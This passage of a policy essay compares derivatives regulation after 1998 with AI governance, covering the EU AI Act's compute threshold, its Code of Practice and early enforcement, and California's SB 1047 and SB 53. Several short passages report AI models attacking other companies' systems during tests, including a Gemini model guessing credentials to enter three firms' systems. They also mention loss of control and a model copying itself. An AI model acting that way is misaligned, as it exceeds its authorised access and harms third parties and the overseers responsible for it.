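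People usually measure this market by notional value, the amount used to calculate the payments. If two firms swap interest payments on $100 million and the rates differ by 1 percentage point, one pays the other $1 million a year. The risk is therefore much smaller than the notional total, but outsiders cannot tell who bears it.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures exchanges, had exempted most swaps from its rules in 1993 but kept its power to act against fraud and manipulation. By mid-1997 the main interest-rate and currency contracts had a notional value of $28.7 trillion and a market value of perhaps $860 billion, according to the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998). Government auditors had identified 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives.

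The CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, published that document on 7 May 1998 to ask whether the exemption still made sense. It requested evidence on whether dealers should register, hold capital, keep records and report their trades, and whether clearing houses should stand between buyers and sellers. The agency said it had "no preconceived result in mind", that existing exemptions remained in force, and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

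The same day, the Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission expressed "grave concerns" about the move (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, *Joint Statement*, 1998). They questioned the CFTC's authority and warned of legal uncertainty. Officials had already argued about the issue at a meeting in April, according to documents described in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. In his *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry*, Summers called the inquiry a serious concern for everyone with an interest in the market.

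The opponents' legal argument had some merit. American law required futures to trade on a regulated exchange. If a court decided that swaps were futures, a firm that had lost money on a swap might claim that the contract was void. The SEC complained that the CFTC could not discuss conditions for exempting swaps without implying that they might be futures. But Congress could have declared the contracts enforceable and still required dealers to report them. Instead, the opponents proposed a bill to restrain the CFTC. In *Testimony Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born (1998) warned that the bill would stop her agency from acting in an emergency.

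### From Long-Term Capital Management to AIG

Within two months there was an emergency at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates. The fund had begun 1998 with about $28 of assets for every dollar of its own money, so a fall of less than 4 percent in the value of its assets would wipe it out. It also held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August, markets that the fund had expected to move separately fell together, and the fund lost more than $4 billion over the year.

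The fund had contracts with dozens of banks, and none of them knew its total position. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that the banks would all sell at once if the fund collapsed. In September it brought them together, and 14 firms put about $3.6 billion of their own money into the fund.

This was good evidence that hidden exposures could threaten the whole financial system, but Congress responded by freezing the CFTC's rulemaking on swaps for six months. It also asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the main regulators, to study the market. A committee chairman told a U.S. Senate hearing that both the fund's near collapse and the CFTC's inquiry had prompted the request. Born had left by the time the group unanimously recommended keeping most private derivatives outside the law the CFTC enforces.

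In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which excluded most derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from CFTC regulation, sharply limited the SEC's power over swaps, and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied. The act gave the market legal certainty, but a regulator that later wanted more information would need another act of Congress.

The notional value of private derivatives grew from about $72 trillion in June 1998 to more than $670 trillion in June 2008, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The act cannot explain all of this growth, because the market was already growing quickly under the 1993 exemption and much of it was outside the United States.

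One of the newer products was the credit default swap, which works like insurance on a bond. The insurer AIG sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt. A hypothetical firm that insures $10 billion of bonds for 0.1 percent a year earns $10 million annually. If the bonds' market price falls by a fifth, the contract may require the firm to hand over $2 billion in collateral immediately, equal to 200 years of that income, even if no bond has defaulted. A regulated insurer would have had to keep reserves against the loss.

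In September 2008, as mortgage-related bonds fell and rating agencies downgraded AIG, its customers demanded collateral that it did not have. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion. Taxpayers got the money back with a profit of nearly $23 billion, but millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the wider crisis.

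The official inquiry into the crisis called the 2000 act "a key turning point", though four of its ten members dissented. The mortgage boom would have caused heavy losses even without derivatives, and AIG also lost billions by lending out securities. It is also uncertain whether Born's inquiry would have led to rules on credit default swaps, which were a small product in 1998. But capital and collateral requirements would have made AIG's swaps business much less attractive, and reporting requirements would at least have let someone total the payments it had promised.

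In July 2010 Congress largely adopted the measures that the CFTC had asked about. The Dodd-Frank Act requires dealers to register and report their trades, sends standardised swaps through clearing houses, and requires collateral for many of the rest. Regulators took until 2022 to phase in the collateral rules. The reform has not shrunk the market. Notional value reached $846 trillion in June 2025, according to BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025). The industry's trade association, ISDA, reports growth of 20.7 percent over the whole of 2025 in *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026). The market value in June 2025 was $21.8 trillion, close to its level in mid-2008.

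### Why one mistake became an emergency

Most online harms fall on particular people. Herrick's ordeal did not cause anyone else's, and Grindr could have failed without causing other companies to fail. AIG's losses, by contrast, would have spread to the banks that had bought its protection, and then to the banks that had lent to them. When losses spread this way, even a firm that manages its own risks well can fail because of another firm's losses.

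Missing information made this worse. A private swap is known only to the two firms that signed it, whereas anyone can read a public post, even though platforms keep much of their data to themselves. The BIS collects derivatives statistics because the markets lacked transparency, but market totals do not show which firm is about to run out of money. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, traders feared that sellers of protection on its debt might owe up to $400 billion. Once the contracts had offset each other, the main settlement in October required only about $5 billion, so better records would have prevented some of the panic.

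Both mistakes were hard to undo. Congress can still change the rules for online platforms, but only over the objections of companies and users who depend on the current ones. It changed the rules for derivatives within two years of the crash because the harm was sudden and obvious. Slow harm gives regulators more time to respond but less political reason to act.

### What later rules can cost

Regulating a mature market can also cause harm. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, gave people more control over their personal data and exposed companies to fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied its effects on mobile apps.

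The researchers checked Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, collecting data on 4.1 million apps. They often found new apps some time after launch, so they compared launches over equal periods to avoid treating apps they had not yet found as missing. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches fell by 47.2 percent.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of launches, so the lost apps included many that people would have used. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. The economists estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps. They did not put a value on better privacy, so the estimate does not show whether the law did more harm than good.

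Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had mostly measured Google's own clean-up of its app store. Google had begun removing outdated and low-quality apps, and nearly 117,000 disappeared on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. Europe also produced less than 18 percent of the revenue from Google's store.

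This objection is strong against the figure for disappearing apps but weaker against the figure for launches, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. The cause of that fall is still uncertain, because Apple had started rejecting apps made from commercial templates in 2017, and the EU law covered developers worldwide, which left no clean comparison group. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had cancelled a launch. The survey missed developers who had already quit, but it is evidence of a real loss of apps, though probably well below a third of the total.

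### The internet as a model for AI

Adam Thierer has long presented the American internet policies of the 1990s as a model for new technologies, and he extended the argument to AI in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023). *The Proper Governance Default for AI* also argues for permissionless innovation, but does not rely on that history.

The app study gives some support to Thierer's complaint about products that never appear. If nobody can predict which products will succeed, a rule that discourages launches will also prevent some of the best ones. But the internet is a poor precedent for AI models that could cause losses across many companies at once, because its failures were mostly local. It also lacked the lawsuits that Thierer relies on to correct mistakes.

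AI companies may not get the legal protection that Section 230 gives platforms. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued before the Senate in March 2026 that the law would not protect them from lawsuits over their products' output, because AI products generate that output themselves rather than hosting what users write, as platforms do. If courts agree, they can develop standards of care for chatbots case by case, which Section 230 kept them from doing for platforms.

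### Finance as a model for AI

Kolt's article "Algorithmic Black Swans" draws on financial regulation, public health and climate policy to propose five principles for regulating AI. Regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use a diverse set of policies, choose ones they can scale up, keep experimenting with new ones, and give more weight to worst cases when they compare costs and benefits. He argues that regulators can't leave this to the market, because AI companies compete on performance and do not pay for harm to society in general.

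The advice to diversify comes from investing, where a mixed portfolio is safer only if its assets do not all lose value together. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998 when many of its positions did. Similarly, three AI rules that all rely on the developer's own safety tests would fail together if the tests were wrong, so one of them should rely on something else, such as security inspections. But investors can use past prices to estimate how often two assets fall together, and AI regulators have no comparable record.

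*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows more directly from the banking rules adopted after 2008. Under those rules, regulators check each bank and also watch for risks building up across the financial system. Mehta argues that current AI policy focuses mostly on individual companies. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards might work on similar models elsewhere, and no company would see the pattern.

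His proposal covers AI that companies use internally. Company staff and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, who would pass them to specialist teams with response plans already prepared. Companies would also calculate three scores for each model. One estimates how far the damage could spread:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

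Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely connected systems in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 scores 5. If the company connects it to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.6, it scores 30 without any retraining.

Another score counts the hours that testers have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours by an outsider who can only send the model questions count as 200, but all 1,000 would count if the outsider had full access to the model's internals. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Worse scores would trigger stricter controls, such as network isolation or an outside audit. Requirements would also tighten when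 capabilities were rising quickly across the industry, much as bank regulators can demand more capital during a lending boom.

Companies would have an incentive to manipulate the scores. Banks did this with their own risk models, so regulators required a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables and audits for AI. He also worries that officials could use the reports for surveillance or to punish companies they dislike, so he wants limits on the use of the data and an expiry date for the system.

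Nobody has tested the proposal, and Mehta acknowledges where the comparison with banks fails. Unlike a bank, an AI model has no balance sheet that must add up and that an auditor can check. No market constantly reprices the danger from a model the way traders reprice a bank's debt as they learn about its risks. Bank regulators also had decades of reports before they could measure how closely banks were connected. Without such records for AI, the scores could make supervision look more rigorous than it is.

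The largest difference between derivatives and frontier AI is what a government can do when prevention fails. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could lend AIG $85 billion within days because a central bank can create money. Governments have no equivalent way to contain an AI system that has copied itself beyond its developer's control.

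## The European Union's AI Act: duties triggered by scale and filled in later

A government has more reason to act before a disaster if it could not contain one. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on developers of the most powerful AI models before anyone has shown that a model is harmful, but it doesn't require them to get permission to release a model. Lawmakers wrote the duties in broad terms and left most of the detail to later documents.

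The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, sorted AI mainly by use. It banned a few uses and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use. The Parliament and the national governments added a separate chapter for them during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law.

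The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through products built on them.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Commission cannot test every model to find out which ones are the most advanced, so computing power serves as a first filter. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (1 followed by 25 zeros). An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The usual estimate of the total is

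operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
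|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | 101% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1,200% |

The first row is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, so only those count.

A developer plans both numbers before training, so it can tell in advance whether it will cross the threshold. Lawmakers expected developers to do this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If its arguments are too weak, the model stays in the stricter category, so the developer bears the burden of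 proof.

For a model below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission, which can designate it as a systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the model's autonomy and how many people use it. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

### Precaution without a licence

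Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
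- protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against attack.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties still apply to models released under an open-source licence.

This is precaution in the weaker sense. A developer must produce evidence because its model is large, even if no one has yet shown that the model is dangerous. But no official has to approve the evidence. Unlike a new drug, a model with poor evidence behind it may already have millions of users by the time the regulator objects.

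The Commission also has to do more work before it can order new safeguards. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so the burden of proof shifts to the regulator. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model if this is "necessary and appropriate", a vaguer condition that leaves plenty of room for argument in court.

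Other parts of the Act are adaptive. The Commission can change the threshold by itself unless the Parliament or the national governments object, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when technical progress makes a change necessary. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that deserves designation and, under Article 91, ask it to demand information from a developer. But the threshold has no expiry date, so it stays the same until the Commission decides it is out of date.

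### What the Code of Practice requires

Article 55 leaves open which tests to run and how much risk is too much, and the Code of Practice is meant to supply that detail. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months, and published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. A formal European standard will eventually replace the Code as a way to show compliance.

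The chapter on the most advanced models, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, takes a signatory through these steps:

1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will manage systemic risks, gives the AI Office a copy, and reviews the framework at least once a year.
2. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others that its model might pose.
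3. **Analyse them.** The company tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Outside evaluators normally take part, unless the company can find none who are qualified or the model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed.
4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The company compares the results with limits it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is too high, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, then assess it again.
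5. **Protect the model.** Security measures must guard the weights against outside hackers and the company's own staff.
6. **Report.** The AI Office normally receives a detailed report on the model by the time of release. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

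| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These reports could become one of the most useful parts of the system because they would give the AI Office a more complete record than existing voluntary databases do. But outside researchers will learn little from them if they stay confidential.

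### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Several others are small firms unlikely to have a model above the threshold. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on copyright and transparency.

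Before the Commission published the first list of signatories, Meta had announced that it would not sign the Code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). No major Chinese developer is on the list either. The law still binds these companies if they offer models in the EU, but the AI Office has to judge each company's methods separately. That takes more work than checking a signatory against the Code, and the companies that refused to sign do not necessarily pose the lowest risks.

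Signing the Code can help a company that faces a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the fine.

### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

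In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says that it still prefers informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and that its formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request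 for information" but were not that simple. Companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

In October it became public that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models attacked other companies during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first real test of the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, suggested that companies' warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act, however, allows a developer to release a dangerous model if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

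As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model, or ordered one to change or withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a European investigation, so this is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to use these powers. It is also too early to know whether the Act has prevented any harm. The Commission's main evidence that the rules work is that companies have handed over information, but it has declined to give details.

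### Does the Act cover testing?

The incidents happened during testing, and it is unclear how far the Act applies at that stage. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development and leave Europeans unprotected. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express).

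The wording gives some support to both sides. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are put on the market, but Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The most natural reading is probably that a developer has duties while building a model that it later sells, but may have none for a model that never leaves the company. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their most capable systems for internal use, so this gap could become more important.

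The legal question has become harder to avoid as incidents accumulate. In September, Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers reach in such cases.

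The AI Office needs enough staff to use even its clear powers, and Benifei considers its staff of about 125 far too small. It also depends on access to models that are mostly American. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US government issued export control orders, and an EU official told AFP anonymously that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but a fine does not help much if the developer's own government forbids it to comply.

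### The delay for high-risk uses

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, lawmakers postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those high-risk rules were due to apply.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
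| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet broad legal requirements before the documents explaining how to do so were available. This is a risk of any law whose details come later. The Code of Practice came out about two months after its May 2025 deadline, but still before the duties began.

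In November 2025, the Commission had proposed tying the new start date to the availability of standards, but no later than the present dates. Lawmakers dropped the link to standards and kept the dates. This gives companies a firm timetable, but lawmakers will face the same choice again if the standards are not ready in late 2027.

The delay also leaves people who apply for jobs or loans with less protection against faulty systems for an extra 16 months. Its effect can last longer, because a high-risk system that is on the market before its new deadline generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company can therefore avoid the rules for years by launching early.

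Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The Omnibus gave the AI Office more power over AI systems that companies build on their own models. It also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. This ban began to apply on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

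The EU can evidently change a technology law quickly when a deadline is close. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, while the reform of the rules on gene-edited plants took almost three years. Updating the computing threshold should be easier than either because it does not need a new law, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ when the Omnibus took effect.

### Is computing power still a good measure?

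Training computation was a reasonable guide to capability when lawmakers chose the threshold in 2023, because developers mostly improved their models by making them larger and training them on more data. It has since become less reliable. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ three years later. At the slowest rate in the range, it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴, still well below the threshold.

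LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names two other developments that weaken the measure. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities at much lower cost. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, can add a lot of capability for relatively little extra computation. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each answer, which doesn't add to its training computation.

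These trends suggest lowering the threshold, but there is an equally strong reason to raise it. The Commission defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", and models that were advanced in 2023 are now ordinary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to Bertuzzi's earlier article, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

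A higher threshold spares more ordinary models but misses more small, capable ones, and a lower threshold does the opposite, so no single number can solve both problems. Adding capability tests would help, and Article 51 lets the Commission add them. But a developer can calculate the amount of computation before training starts, whereas it can get test results only after at least some of the training.

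That advantage is the main argument for keeping some threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training computation is best used as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued the same year that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for existing thresholds to work well. The Act partly follows the first view, since developers can contest the classification and the Commission can designate smaller models. As with breeding methods in European crop law, the trigger is easy to identify but is only a rough proxy for the danger.

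Wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a dangerous one, because the harmless model's developer has good reason to tell the Commission. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, a small office or its scientific panel has to notice it and argue for designation. In 2026 the Commission described the threshold as "currently under review" in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, without giving a date for a decision.

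### The cost for European companies

In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules made it harder for Europe to compete. Mistral signed the Code of Practice the same month.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what Article 55 costs a developer, but rough arithmetic suggests that the cost would be largest, relative to training costs, for companies whose models are just above the threshold. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training and rents for perhaps $2 an hour. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million, and training the trillion-parameter model in the table above would cost nearly $170 million. If the tests, reports and security measures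 cost $2 million for either model, they would add 14 percent to the cost of the smaller training run and about 1 percent to the larger one.

The best reply is that few European companies train models this large, and the rules apply equally to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. The Code also lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways. Many more European companies build products on other companies' models, and they benefit if the developer has tested the model properly. Since 31 July 2026, they have been able to report a developer's violations through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complaint about cost is still a fair argument for raising the threshold, because training a model that reaches it keeps getting cheaper, and companies with only a few dozen employees could soon afford to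 do so.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

In the fourth step of the Code, a company decides whether its model's risks are acceptable, using a limit it chooses itself. Unlike the American and British nuclear regulators, the Code's drafters did not set a number. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk for its models, usually in terms of what the models can do, and explain why a given level is acceptable. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models, follow the Code carefully and reach opposite decisions about release.

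Companies also have a reason to set high limits, since a strict limit may delay a product while a competitor releases a similar model. The Code requires a safety margin below the limit, but that margin doesn't protect anyone if the limit is too high.

Supporters of the Code can answer that nobody has the failure rates needed to justify a common limit, so any number the experts chose in 2025 would have been close to a guess. Making companies commit to limits in advance is still better than letting them decide after they have seen the test results and announced a launch date. The Commission also receives every signatory's framework and can compare them more fully than any competitor or outside researcher can.

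This answer depends on what the Commission does with the comparison. If it finds that one company accepts much more risk than the others, it can ask that company to explain. But a company that has given detailed reasons for its limit may reasonably ask what the correct limit would have been. The Commission would then have to set its own limit or accept that the most permissive signatory has set the limit for everybody in Europe.

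## California, New York and Illinois: from a duty to prevent harm to a duty to disclose

Under the European Code of Practice, each developer decides how much risk is too much. California nearly took that decision away from developers. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden them to release a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which lets developers choose their own limits but requires the largest developers to publish their limits and follow them. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, despite President Trump's attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

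### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

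A developer's duties would have begun before training. The developer would have had to protect the model against even sophisticated attackers, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety protocol. The protocol would have had to describe how the developer would test the model, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the protocol had been followed.

The next set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything except training and testing. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model or use it beyond training and testing. This ban would have applied even to models used only within the company.

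The developer would have made its own judgement about the model without an official's prior approval, and the state attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. "Reasonable care" is the usual standard in American negligence law. Judges often explain it with a comparison that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947: a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in the harm's probability. By that test, a developer should spend $5 million on a safeguard against a $500 million cyberattack if the safeguard lowers the chance of the attack by more than 1 percentage point. A court would have needed the same probability that regulators need and don't have, though it would at least have known about any harm that had already occurred.

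The bill gave the court some guidance. The court could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and consider how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

The shutdown duty was narrower than some critics feared. It covered training and the copies under the developer's control, so a company would not have had to recall weights it had published. But the duty of reasonable care extended to copies that other people had modified, unless those people had used enough computing power to count as developers themselves. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in 2024 that this responsibility would discourage companies from publishing models and so hurt academic research. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and the AI researchers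 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarises his main objection as being that the bill regulated models by their size rather than the risk of their use. A small model that helps to run a power grid could escape the rules, while a large one that answers customers' questions would have to meet strict standards. He warned in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted adaptable rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

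The objection to regulating models by size is fair, since computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. But SB 53, which Newsom signed, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, which he vetoed, and its requirements depend no more on how customers use a model. The main change was what happens to a model above the threshold. A rough threshold is much easier to defend when wrongly covering a harmless model means some paperwork for its developer than when it may delay or prevent a release.

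### "Trust but verify"

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to advise the state: Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

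The idea is that developers know the most about their models, so the state can leave a lot of technical decisions to them, provided that outsiders can check what they claim. The report recommended several ways to check:

- developers disclose how they test and secure their models;
- independent researchers assess the models, with legal protection for work done in good faith;
- employees can report dangers without losing their jobs;
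- developers and users report harmful incidents to the government.

Part of the argument for disclosure was historical. Tobacco companies had evidence that smoking caused cancer, and oil companies made fairly accurate forecasts of global warming, while both publicly cast doubt on the science. If they had been required to disclose their research, governments could have acted sooner. The comparison fits dangers a company already knows about better than those it has not yet discovered, which are a large part of the worry about frontier AI.

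The experts thought governments should act on evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and experience in other industries, as well as on harms that have already happened. In their view, the evidence that AI could help people make weapons had grown since the veto. They also advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which companies to regulate.

Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a more modest bill he had already introduced. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report's emphasis on transparency may have encouraged him to go ahead. The new law's findings follow the report closely, naming whistleblower protection and public information as key tools for transparency, but they leave out the independent assessments that the experts had also recommended.

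### The two bills compared

The full text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, shows how much changed in a year.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies | All developers of such models, and operators of large computing clusters | All developers of such models, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
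| Before training | Security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | No specific duty |
| Before release | Test the model and take reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model, with a summary of any risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
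| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
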